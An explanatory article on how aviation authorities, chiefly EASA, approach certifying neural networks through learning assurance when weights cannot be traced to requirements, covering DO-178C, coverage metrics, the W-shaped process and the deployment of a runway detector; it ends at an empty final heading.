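# Learning assurance and the certification of neural networks without explaining their weights

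## Why do a neural network's weights defeat the usual certification methods?

Learning assurance is an approach to certifying neural networks that developed mainly in European aviation. Engineers control and check the training data, the training process and the resulting performance, but do not try to explain what the numbers inside the network do. The approach exists because older methods of certifying aircraft software rely on engineers being able to read a line of a program and identify the requirement it implements. Nobody knows how to do that for the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what a modern neural network computes.

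Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the safety rules. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. For most equipment on a large aeroplane, the manufacturer has to show that the equipment works properly in the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that its failures are rare in proportion to the harm they could do.

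### Severity, rates and levels

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions by their effects and sets a tolerable rate for each class. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, uses a matching scale of letters to set how rigorously developers must work.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | Level |
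|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
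| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one event in a billion flight hours, which a single aeroplane flying day and night would take about 114,000 years to accumulate. The FAA treats these figures as aids to engineering judgement, and meeting them provides some of the evidence for approval but not necessarily all of it. A separate rule prohibits any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

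The letter in the last column is the development assurance level (DAL), which depends on what the equipment is used for. Suppose a neural network finds the runway in a camera image while an aircraft approaches to land, and places it fifty metres too far left. The error is a nuisance if the network only draws an outline on a display, in clear weather, for a pilot who is looking out of the window. It could destroy the aircraft if an autopilot is steering by the network alone in low cloud. In a case study that Holzapfel co-wrote, the level of a network that reads runway signs similarly ranges from D to B, depending on how the crew or the aircraft uses the output.

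A pump wears out, so engineers can estimate how often pumps fail, but a program fails because of a mistake that was in it from the start. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) explain in *AFE 87 Final Report* that safety assessors therefore give software no failure rate. The assessors assume that developers who follow the process for the assigned level will leave no design error that could contribute to the hazard. So nobody measures a Level A program against the figure of 10⁻⁹ (and testing probably couldn't do so), and the safety claim rests entirely on the process.

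### Tracing a program in both directions

Under DO-178C, developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from, and then write the source code and turn it into the executable program. At each step they record links in both directions. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) state the principle that every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to code. The links show that the programmers implemented every requirement and added no code that the requirements don't call for.

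Testing follows the same logic. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, never from the code. To examine coverage, they first check that every requirement has tests, then measure which parts of the code those tests never reached. Unreached code may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program contains an unintended function.

Structural coverage is mainly meant to catch that last possibility. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a toy program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number. If the input is 32 bits long, a random test has about one chance in four billion of hitting that number. Structural coverage still leads to the fault, because it shows that no test has run the faulty branch, and a person can then read that code.

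The required coverage gets stricter as the software level rises. Suppose a line of code sounds an alert when the aircraft is below 200 feet and the runway is not in sight. Statement coverage needs one test that reaches the alert. Decision coverage needs one test in which the alert sounds and another in which it does not. Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition changes the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition false, and one with only the visibility condition false. Hayhurst's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* teaches assessors to check MC/DC in five steps.

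According to Redman and colleagues, traced requirements and a readable structure together let the manufacturer claim that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else. Performance tests can support the first claim, but the second requires someone to inspect the software's internals.

### What is inside the runway detector

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic arranged in layers of nodes. Each node takes the numbers a₁ to aₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through an activation function f:

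output = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the runway detector, the first layer receives the pixels of a camera frame, and the last layer might give the positions of the runway's four corners.

A training algorithm, not an engineer, sets the weights. The training data here are images of approaches in which someone has marked the runway. The algorithm repeatedly runs these images through the network, computes how far the outputs are from the marks, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The developers then measure the network's performance on test data, images not used in training, to see how well it handles new scenes. For aircraft, they then freeze the weights so that the network in flight is the one they tested.

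Certification copes well with ordinary sensors, but engineers use neural networks because they often do far better than hand-written rules at tasks such as interpreting camera images. Gariel and colleagues compare a camera with a radar. A radar emits its own energy, physicists understand each step from the pulse to the echo, and an engineer can derive the detection method from first principles. A camera image changes with light, weather and background in ways that nobody can practically model. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft, used a runway detector as their working case when they drew up guidelines on learning assurance.

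### Where the chain breaks

An engineer can print every weight in the detector, and the list completely describes what the network computes. It is useless for tracing, however, because it does not describe the intended behaviour, as Redman and colleagues observe. A reviewer could not point to any weight and say which requirement it is there to meet. The program around the weights does not help either. It multiplies and adds, and the same program would read runway signs if someone loaded the weights of a network of the same shape trained for that task.

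If training is deterministic, developers can still trace where a weight came from, but DO-178C requires them to show what it is for. Gariel and colleagues point out that four things then determine the finished detector: the training code, the starting weights, the training data and the code that runs the network in flight. Developers can put all four under version control and reproduce the weights exactly.

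*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes training the network before software development begins and using the finished model as the low-level requirements. A programmer can code these requirements and trace the code back to them, because the model is a list of sums. The paper locates the problem in the earlier step, where reviewers must confirm that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the high-level ones. They cannot do this because they cannot read the weights.

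DO-178C has another category that weights seem to fit, the parameter data item, which is meant for configuration tables and databases that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. But developers who use it have to verify all the behaviour that results from the contents. This is reasonable for a small table, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network.

One way around this problem is to use neural networks only where their worst failure would be minor. Such software falls under Level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, so the network can meet the existing standard as written. The network that draws an outline on the pilot's display might qualify, but the detector that steers the autopilot would not.

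The claim that nobody can trace a neural network's weights is less firm than its frequent repetition suggests. Dmitriev and colleagues write that engineers *assume* tracing them is practically impossible because people generally cannot comprehend the models. That reflects people's present skill, which better tools for reading networks could improve.

The failure of structural coverage, by contrast, has been measured. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks trained on five datasets, including driving scenes and photographs, and found that for most of them a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code. Different inputs take different paths through ordinary software, but a network sends every image through the same sums, as the formula above shows. Its code contains hardly any decisions except the ReLU's check of whether a sum is above zero, and with thousands of nodes that check will come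 out both ways within one frame. A manufacturer could therefore run its detector on a single photograph of one runway in sunny weather and truthfully report complete coverage.

Researchers have tried to repair the measure by counting nodes instead of lines of code. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of nodes whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. The single input that had run all the code typically activated fewer than 10% of the nodes, so the new measure looked promising. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. This is consistent with the low count, because the computer evaluates every node each time but only those above the threshold count as active. Pei and colleagues searched for inputs that both raised neuron coverage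 and made similar networks disagree, and they found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network steered correctly on an image but turned the wrong way, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Neuron coverage, though, has proved a poor standard for deciding when a network has been tested enough. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which about 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and gives the example of a small digit-reading network that needed only two. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes several finer measures, including a version of MC/DC for networks, but there is little evidence that any of them tracks safety. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports that preliminary experiments found no significant correlation between current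 coverage measures and either performance or resistance to adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause an error. The same paper makes a more serious objection that would apply even to a better measure. High coverage means that the tests exercised the features the network learned in training. If neither the training images nor the test images show snow on a runway, for example, coverage can be perfect even though the network has never been trained or tested on snowy runways.

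Even with a better coverage count, reviewers could not handle a node that the tests miss the way they handle a missed line of ordinary code. They can read the line and decide whether it belongs, but a node has nothing to read.

Tracing also needs a written requirement to trace to, and some of what a detector must do is hard to write down. A manufacturer can require the detector to place the runway within so many pixels under stated conditions of light and weather, but it is harder to specify what counts as a runway in the image. Redman and colleagues discuss the same problem in car safety, where the difficulty is specifying how to recognise a pedestrian. In practice, the labelled images stand in for that part of the specification. They conclude that, with today's technology, a training set is not an adequate substitute, because nobody can guarantee that it is complete or even representative.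 Human review of the images is also a weaker check than usual, because variations too slight for a reviewer to notice can change a network's output.

### The two gap analyses

The AFE 87 report was the first of two industry studies to reach this conclusion. It came from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research body at Texas A&M University, and the project's members included Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell, Thales, NASA and the FAA. Redman and colleagues call certification of such safety-critical systems "unattainable using existing certification tools and processes". They want to keep the existing standards, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for networks.

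They also describe how the problem affects the design of the aircraft. Engineers commonly run identical software on two or three separate computers, so that one hardware fault cannot take the function away. This protects only against hardware faults, which was enough because everyone trusted the development process to have removed the design errors. If three computers run the same runway detector, an unusual runway that causes an error on one will cause the same error on all three.

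The American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019, published the second study in 2021. SAE's version is *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988), and EUROCAE's is *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022). EUROCAE describes the document as an analysis of how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the study concluded industry would have to develop new means of compliance.

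Both studies compare the text of the standards with the way people build networks. They report no experiments and rest on the judgement of the engineers and officials who would have to sign the approvals. Neither study rejects the standards entirely. Dmitriev and colleagues find that planning, configuration management and quality assurance carry over to a network at any level, but the part of DO-178C that relies on reading the design fails.

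### What an explanation would have to supply

A parameter-level explanation of the runway detector would divide its weights into parts and describe what each part computes. To serve the same purpose as traced code, it would have to meet demanding conditions.

Each part of the network would need a description that a reviewer could compare with a requirement. "These weights pick out the long converging edges of the runway" might be enough, but "These weights raise node 412 when node 96 is high" would only restate the arithmetic. Researchers have a general account, described by Redman and colleagues, in which early layers respond to edges and later ones to shapes and whole objects, but it doesn't link specific weights to specific requirements.

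The description would also have to hold across the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the detector must work. A link between requirement and code is supposed to hold at dusk, in rain, and on runways that appear in no test image, but a heat map that marks the pixels behind one output explains only that output.

The backward direction is the hard one. An explanation of 95% of the weights would be a scientific triumph, but the other 5% could still contain the counterpart of Pei and colleagues' faulty branch. Developers can shrink the problem by pruning, which means deleting the weights and nodes that contribute least. Redman and colleagues note that removing over 90% often reduces performance only slightly, and they liken the practice to removing dead code. The comparison is imperfect because dead code does nothing for any input, whereas a weight that hardly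 matters on average may matter a good deal on one rare image. Every surviving weight would therefore need a purpose, or a demonstration that it can do no harm. If the explanation achieved that, test coverage would be informative again, because reviewers would know the function of any part that no test had exercised and could judge whether the gap was serious.

Even a perfect explanation of a network's weights would not settle the whole case for certification. The FAA has been developing a more general test for approval, the Overarching Properties, with three elements: intent (the defined behaviour is the behaviour people want), correctness (the implementation matches the definition) and innocuity (anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety). Knowing what the weights compute would help with correctness and might settle innocuity, but it would not establish intent,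 which depends on whether the requirements and the labelled images captured the right idea of a runway. For example, airports paint large crosses on closed runways. If no training image showed a cross, a full explanation of the weights would describe nothing that responds to crosses, and a reviewer would notice the gap only if they already knew that crosses matter.

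## What does learning assurance offer in place of an explanation of the weights?

A certifier who cannot read a network's weights can still examine how the developers produced them and how well the finished network performs. Learning assurance is a disciplined way to do both. For the painted crosses on closed runways, the certifier would look for crosses in the list of conditions the detector must handle, and then in the training and test images.

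EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines learning assurance as all the "planned and systematic actions" a manufacturer takes to show, with adequate confidence, that it has identified and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting "AI/ML constituent" must satisfy its requirements at a specified level of performance, and must generalise and withstand disturbances well enough. EASA presents learning assurance as an extension of the development assurance that already governs aircraft software.

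### The definition, clause by clause

"Planned" means that the manufacturer commits to a method at the start. EASA expects a written plan that covers every step of the learning process and the proposed way to show compliance with each objective.

Adequate confidence is less than proof, and the level required depends on how much harm an error could do. For example, EASA expects training and test data to be strictly separate in critical applications, but might tolerate some overlap where an error would do little harm.

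Learning assurance is meant to catch errors in the learning process, such as a runway corner marked in the wrong place, a type of airport that nobody photographed, or a test image accidentally included in the training set. Assessors rely on the development process, as they do with ordinary software, but engineers now look for mistakes in data and training as well as in requirements and code.

The claim applies to the AI/ML constituent, a bounded set of hardware and software that contains the trained model and the conventional processing on either side of it. For the runway detector, this might include the code that resizes each camera frame and converts the four detected corners into a position relative to the runway. If the conventional code reliably rejects impossible sets of corners, a network mistake that produces one need not make the constituent fail.

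The phrase "at a specified level of performance" allows for the errors that neural networks make. If an ordinary program computes a wrong altitude for one input, it contains a mistake that someone has to fix. A runway detector will misplace some runways, so its requirements have to state how often it may do so and by how much.

The last clause, on generalisation and robustness, is the most demanding. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises what EASA wants here as quantifiable generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the entire ODD. A generalisation bound is an upper limit, which holds with a stated probability, on how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data. The evidence of stability has to cover rare values of individual conditions and rare combinations of conditions, such as a low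 sun over a wet runway.

The definition does not cover what a weight computes, but in the sentence before it EASA describes the aim as "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable". Whether learning assurance opens the box at all depends on what counts as an explanation.

### Four things people call explaining a network

The word "explanation" covers answers to at least four different questions. The answers below are for the runway detector, with invented figures.

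| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the network give this output? | In this frame, the pixels along the left edge of the runway had the most influence on the left-hand corners. |
| How does the network behave overall? | In daylight, with visibility above five kilometres, it places all four corners within ten pixels in 99.9% of frames. |
| What do its weights compute? | These weights pick out long converging edges, and those combine the edges into the outline of a runway. |
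| How did the developers make it, and how well does it perform? | They collected images across a stated range of conditions, trained the network to a plan, and measured its errors on approaches it had never seen. |

The answer about overall behaviour, if someone can justify it, is a global account. The answer about the weights is a parameter-level explanation.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the public report of a joint project by EASA and Daedalean that ended in 2021, is the closest official treatment of these distinctions. It separates explanations of one output from explanations of the system, which leaves three of the four questions in a single category. An answer to one of those three can then easily look like an answer to another.

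They also use a finer division from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton. A model has simulatability if a person can follow all of it, decomposability if a person can understand its components, and algorithmic transparency if a person can understand how it learned. A formula with fewer than ten variables, each with an obvious meaning, has all three properties, while a deep network clearly lacks simulatability.

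### The claim that one can replace the other

Cima and colleagues argue that a deep network can have a global explanation other than the model itself. This explanation consists of the data, the mathematics of generalisation and the W-shaped process, which adds a second V, for data and learning, to the usual V-shaped development cycle. They say it provides algorithmic transparency and "partial decomposability". The decomposability is partial because a reviewer can understand the inputs and the sequence of operations but not the parameters.

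The claim is that a rigorous record of how developers made and tested a network can justify a global account of its behaviour without a parameter-level explanation.

Learning assurance is attractive in practice because people can finish the review, whereas nobody could review millions of weights in the same way. A pilot or other subject expert examines the images, which people have to label anyway, and a machine-learning specialist checks the statistical argument.

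The record may justify the claim that the detector rarely misplaces a runway, but it gives almost no explanation of why. That may not matter for much of certification, because the rules mostly concern whether equipment works and how often it fails. It matters more for the second claim that traced software supports, that the program does nothing beyond its requirements, because a network with an excellent error rate can still do something bizarre on one image in a million.

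Cima and colleagues go further in one passage, claiming that sound data, combined with learning assurance, amount to "a mathematical proof" that the system is correct. This claim is too strong, because the mathematics can limit the probability of error only if the data match the operating conditions, and no theorem establishes that they do. Later in the same chapter, Cima and colleagues describe the product more modestly, as probability distributions for the ways the model can fail.

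They also compare networks with people. Nobody can explain a pilot's landing neuron by neuron, and aviation relies on training, checklists and tests instead. They conclude that learning assurance gives a stronger global explanation than anyone has for complex human decisions. The comparison shows that aviation already trusts decision-makers whose inner workings are obscure. It is a weaker reason to trust a network because, as they acknowledge, people can generally cope with situations outside their training, or at least explain their thinking, and we have some 200,000 years of experience with human beings.

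### The argument as five premises

The case for the runway detector can be set out as follows.

1. *The manufacturer has specified the domain.* The ODD correctly lists all the conditions in which the detector must work.
2. *The data match the domain.* The images and their labels are accurate, cover the whole ODD, and show its conditions in the proportions that flights will meet.
3. *The developers controlled the training.* They followed their plan, recorded what they did, and kept the test images out of both the training and the choice of model.
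4. *Performance generalises.* The detector meets its requirements on the test images, a statistical argument extends that result to new images from the same domain, and further tests show that disturbances do not upset it.
5. *The model in the aircraft is the tested one.* Converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour in any way that matters.

Therefore, with the stated confidence, the detector will perform as required throughout its domain, whatever its weights compute.

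The conclusion needs all five premises, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence. Probability theory supports premise 4, on generalisation, but the specification of the domain rests on human judgement. EASA expects subject-matter experts to review the operating conditions, their ranges and how they depend on each other, including conditions that are hard to quantify, such as types of weather. If the experts forget to include closed runways, the statistics will not reveal the omission.

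The data must match the domain both during development and in service. Cima and colleagues require the images collected by developers and those the camera produces in service to come from the same distribution. A sound case could therefore stop being valid after approval if operators began flying to airports with a kind of lighting that the developers never sampled. This is why EASA wants the system to check in flight that its inputs are still within the ODD.

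Control of training includes limits on reusing the test set, which developers can easily break by accident. If they try fifty detectors on the same test images and keep the best, its score will partly reflect luck and overstate how well it performs. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees of generalisation no longer hold.

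The full argument requires much more than a good test score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that in practice, assuring a network often means only evaluating it on test data, which cannot be sufficient. The criticism is fair, since a test score covers only part of premise 4. The paper responds by monitoring the features that a landing network computes between input and output, which comes closer to examining what the weights do.

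### Who needs which explanation

Even if all five premises hold, some people will need explanations that the argument doesn't provide. Cima and colleagues name four groups: regulators, system designers, pilots or other operators, and accident investigators. They expect all four to use explanations of single outputs, and all except the operators to use explanations of the system. Whether a person can understand an explanation depends on how much time and expertise they have.

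A pilot close to landing has only seconds to check a network's output. In the project's main example, a network that detects other aircraft, the pilot could see an enlarged piece of the camera image around each detection. The enlarged image doesn't explain how the network reached its answer, but the pilot can tell at a glance whether there is an aircraft in it. An investigator has much more time and will want to know why the network failed on a particular frame.

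Missed detections are harder to explain. The enlarged picture can confirm that an aircraft is present, but there is no equally simple way to justify reporting nothing, and a missed aircraft may be more dangerous than a false alarm.

Cima and colleagues see explanation methods as useful to designers and regulators mainly for checking the link between the data and the domain. Their aircraft detector once labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a part shaped rather like a cone. Tools that show which shapes a network responds to might help engineers notice such a mistake and look for others like it.

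They also discuss a well-known story, possibly folklore, about a tank detector that had actually learned to tell the time of day. They reply that the data set behind it would break the rules of learning assurance, because tanks should appear equally often at every hour at which the system has to work. This is right, but the rule only helps if someone has listed time of day as an operating condition. Cima and colleagues recognize this, and call incomplete specification of the operating conditions one of the most common pitfalls in machine learning. In their view, explanation methods are another way to find out that a premise of the argument is false, but they don't supply a missing premise, and engineers who apply them blindly may gain only false confidence.

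### How the idea became guidance

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). This led to the *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020), which made learning assurance one of four "building blocks" of trustworthy AI. The others were trustworthiness analysis (which includes the safety, security and ethics assessments), explainability and safety risk mitigation. The plan was to approve systems that assist people by 2025 and reach fully autonomous commercial air transport by 2035, according to *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024).

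Much of the content of learning assurance came from EASA's first joint project with Daedalean, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Its report, CoDANN, introduced the W-shaped process and studied generalisation, using a visual landing system as its example. EASA called it "a first major step" in defining learning assurance. The second project, CoDANN II, ran from July 2020 to May 2021. EASA (2021) listed the role of explainability among the questions on which it had reached a conclusion.

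EASA drew on both projects for a concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, published in December 2021. The definition above appears in Issue 2 of that paper. EASA released a draft of Issue 2 for consultation in February 2023.

None of these documents is law. CoDANN II opens with a disclaimer that nobody should base expectations about future approvals on it, and its co-author Daedalean was trying to bring machine-learning avionics to market. The claim that learning assurance amounts to a global explanation is therefore a technical argument by a regulator's staff and a company with a commercial interest. Issue 2 is closer to official policy, though EASA says it is not yet definitive guidance. EASA has since proposed formal specifications.

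### What EASA keeps besides learning assurance

Issue 2 only partly supports substituting learning assurance for an explanation of the weights. It widens the learning assurance block into "AI assurance", which also includes development explainability, the information that engineers, certifiers and investigators need about how a model produces its results. It moves operational explainability, the information for pilots and other end users, to a block on human factors. In a paper for a 2026 regional meeting of aviation authorities, EASA advised them to consider the themes of its framework together and not as separate checklists.

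EASA keeps development explainability because the W-shaped process "may not necessarily provide sufficient level of transparency" about the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network. The manufacturer has to identify who needs explanations and for what purposes. These should include at least a stronger link between input and output, the detection of remaining bias, and the absence of unintended behaviour. The last is the old requirement that software do only what it is intended to do, and EASA evidently does not think that learning assurance alone is enough to meet it.

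But EASA does not require a parameter-level explanation either. The manufacturer must document methods that explain the model, its individual outputs, or both, so explanations of outputs might be enough. EASA takes its examples of these methods from CoDANN II, which rates the ones for whole models as little more than useful sanity checks. EASA has therefore identified a real gap but suggested weak tools for filling it.

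How much a manufacturer must do depends partly on the development assurance level and partly on the AI level, which describes the system's authority. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who makes and carries out the decisions. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and people monitor it remotely or not at all. A runway detector that draws an outline for the pilot is Level 1. It would be Level 2 if it steered the autopilot under the pilot's supervision, and Level 3 if it landed an aircraft with no pilot involved.

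Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only models that no longer learn once approved. For networks trained on labelled examples, like the runway detector, EASA will not initially accept any constituent that contains items at development assurance level A or B, because it does not yet have a means of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives. This rules out the detector that steers by itself in low cloud, however good its learning assurance is.

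Safety risk mitigation, the remaining block, exists because engineers may not always be able to understand a network's inner workings well enough. Once the manufacturer has planned its other work, it must judge whether gaps in learning assurance or explainability leave too much risk. If they do, it must add protection, such as a monitor that checks the network's output and switches to a conventional backup, or a switch that lets the pilot turn the function off. EASA expects the need for such protection to grow with the AI level and with the harm a failure could cause. The manufacturer may not use it to make up for a deficient safety assessment.

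## How does the W-shaped process work, step by step?

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from the requirements for the whole aircraft to those for each component, build the component at the bottom, and work up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. For a neural network, EASA turns the lower part of the V into a W. Developers prepare the data and train the model on the way down, test the trained model on the way up, then go down again to install it on the aircraft's computer and up to test it there. Ordinary system engineering still covers the upper part, and equipment without machine learning still follows its own V.

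Issue 2 of the guidance breaks this work into coded objectives: DA for development assurance, DM for data management, LM for learning management and IMP for implementation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) provides a real example of such work, a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft that the company Xwing was developing. The paper's process differs in places from EASA's and is a proposal, not an approved method.

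### Requirements for the constituent

The engineers start with the hazards. In the illustrative analysis by Durand and colleagues, failing to detect the runway is a major failure, so the detector gets level C and may fail in at most one approach in 10,000. Their analysis lists only that failure. Reporting the runway fifty metres to the left of its true position would need a separate entry, and perhaps a stricter level.

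Under DA-02, the manufacturer then writes the requirements for the AI/ML constituent, covering safety, security, functions, operation and interfaces. Some of these have no close counterpart in ordinary avionics, such as the requirement to detect when a camera image falls outside the ODD. DA-03 and DA-04 cover the definition of the ODD and the quality that the data must have. Experts review all of this under DA-07, and the step produces a reviewed set of requirements and an outline of the constituent's architecture. The review is meant to catch wrong or missing requirements, such as a missing requirement for what the detector should do when an image shows two parallel runways.

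Developers add more requirements later, when they make choices that the higher-level requirements don't call for. For example, Durand and colleagues discard any detection in which the network's confidence is below 0.7. This reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more runways. DA-08 requires developers to report such choices to the safety assessors, who might otherwise not know about them.

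### Data management

The developers next collect images, label them, prepare them and divide them into three sets (DM-01 to DM-06). They use the training set to determine the weights. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the network and to adjust hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose, such as how far each training step moves the weights. They don't use the test set until the end. Durand and colleagues divided their images as follows.

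| Set | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, synthetic | None | 5,000 |
| Validation, real | 10 | 4,067 |
| Test, real | 9 | 3,488 |

All images from a given landing went into either the development data or the test data, never both. Two consecutive frames of an approach are almost identical, so a network trained on one has effectively been trained on the other. EASA's basic rule for safety-related applications is that the test set should share no data point with the training and validation sets. That rule alone would still allow one frame in training and the other in testing, because they count as different data points.

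They also deliberately trained the network on every runway the aircraft was expected to use, and they call this "healthy" overfitting. The test flights came from the same operation, so they presumably landed on runways the network had been trained on. That is a reasonable test if the aircraft only flies to those airports, but it gives little evidence about airports the airline adds later.

Outside firms labelled the images to precise instructions, and Xwing checked a random sample from each batch. Under DM-07, the manufacturer verifies the data throughout, keeps a record linking each data set to its sources, and makes every operation on the data reproducible. This should catch errors such as misplaced labels, a development camera that differs from the one on the aircraft, and overzealous cleaning. Someone who deletes odd-looking images as outliers may remove the only examples of a rare kind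 of weather.

### Preparing and running the training

Before training starts, the developers document their plan and the results they expect. LM-01 covers the network's architecture. LM-02 covers the training requirements, including the learning algorithm, the method for setting the initial weights, the training hardware and software, and the expected performance on each of the three data sets. It also covers the loss function, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and how it relates to the performance the aircraft needs. With a poorly chosen loss function, the network can steadily improve at the wrong thing, such as drawing a tidy box around the runway while placing the corners badly.

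Durand and colleagues started with a network that other people had trained on everyday photographs and adapted it to runways, a practice known as transfer learning. They showed it four images at a time and adjusted the weights after each group, up to 90,000 times. They kept the version from around the 50,000th adjustment, when the error on the validation images was lowest. After that, the network was fitting peculiarities of its training images.

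LM-05 requires the manufacturer to document the training result. EASA expects the records to include curves of error against training time and performance on the validation set. Under LM-07, the manufacturer must also show that the training is reproducible. If a second run with a different random start produced a much worse detector, the good result from the first run would be partly due to luck.

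### Verifying the trained model

The developers now use the test set for the first time. They measure the trained model's performance on it (LM-09) and pass the results to the safety assessors. They also test the model against its individual requirements (LM-10), apply small disturbances such as sensor noise across the whole ODD (LM-12), and try adverse conditions, images from outside the ODD and inputs designed to fool the network (LM-13). To test the training method itself (LM-11), they replace some training images or introduce labelling errors and see how much the resulting network changes. They also check the generalisation bounds they proposed under LM-04.

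At this stage, the developers should discover whether the network has memorised its training images, or works well on average but badly in fog. If it has either problem, they go back to the data or the training. EASA warns that another round may invalidate the test set, in which case the manufacturer needs a new one, which for a runway detector means more flights.

To illustrate a failed check, Durand and colleagues stopped a simulation-based analysis of their finished detector early, when it put the probability of failure at 0.0058 per approach, 58 times the limit. One remedy was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it met the requirement. The other was to improve the network. For this they suggest a compromise, in which the certification team would tell the developers on what kinds of approach the detector had failed but not give them the images. The team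 could then keep its test set for longer, but not forever, because each hint reveals something about it.

### Why training and flight use different computers

Training runs on clusters of powerful commercial machines, while the network in flight runs on avionics. Cima and colleagues explain that the two environments serve different purposes. Training passes huge numbers of images through the network and works backwards from each error to calculate how every weight contributed to it. The aircraft's computer never does that backward calculation, but it must process images one after another, each within a fixed time, and its hardware must be acceptable to an authority.

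Choosing that hardware is difficult. Cima and colleagues estimated that an object detector handling six 12-megapixel images a second might have 100 million parameters and need about ten trillion operations a second. At the time of their project, general-purpose processors with certification evidence were too slow for this. Graphics processors (GPUs), the usual choice for training, are fast enough, but their makers treat much of how the chips schedule work as a trade secret, so an avionics company struggles to produce certification evidence for them. Programmable or custom chips give the company more control, but it then has to verify its own chip logic.

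The separation also keeps most of the training software out of the certification argument. Under LM-03, a manufacturer has to qualify the training environment for any certification credit it claims from that environment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the preferred approach is to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the inference model, which is the frozen model that runs on the aircraft. A bug in the training software would normally produce a worse network, which tests of the finished network can reveal. However, the tests could miss a bug that harmed the network only in conditions they did not include.

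### What can change on the way to the aircraft

To move the model to the aircraft, the developers freeze the weights, remove everything used only for training, and convert the model to a format the aircraft's computer can run. None of this should change the network's behaviour, but small differences arise because computers round numbers. Conversion software often rearranges sums to make them faster, and the order can change the rounded result. For example, if a computer that keeps about seven digits adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, because it rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. The converted network may therefore give slightly different answers from the same weights.

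Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and time, changes the network more. An eight-bit weight can take only 256 values. If these are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they are about 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.125. The rounding errors largely cancel in most images, but they can matter near a threshold. If the network's confidence in a runway falls from 0.701 to 0.699, a detector with a cut-off of 0.7 reports no runway. The risk with pruning is that a deleted weight may have mattered in a rare scene.

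EASA distinguishes between optimisations that may alter a model's behaviour and those that don't. LM-06 covers the first kind, such as pruning and quantisation. The manufacturer has to document them, assess their effect, and deal with them before the trained model goes through verification. During implementation, EASA allows only optimisations that leave behaviour and performance unchanged. The distinction is not clear-cut, because EASA's examples of harmless changes include the choice of fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers as quantisation does, so in practice the manufacturer has to decide how much difference it will tolerate.

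### Showing that the two models agree

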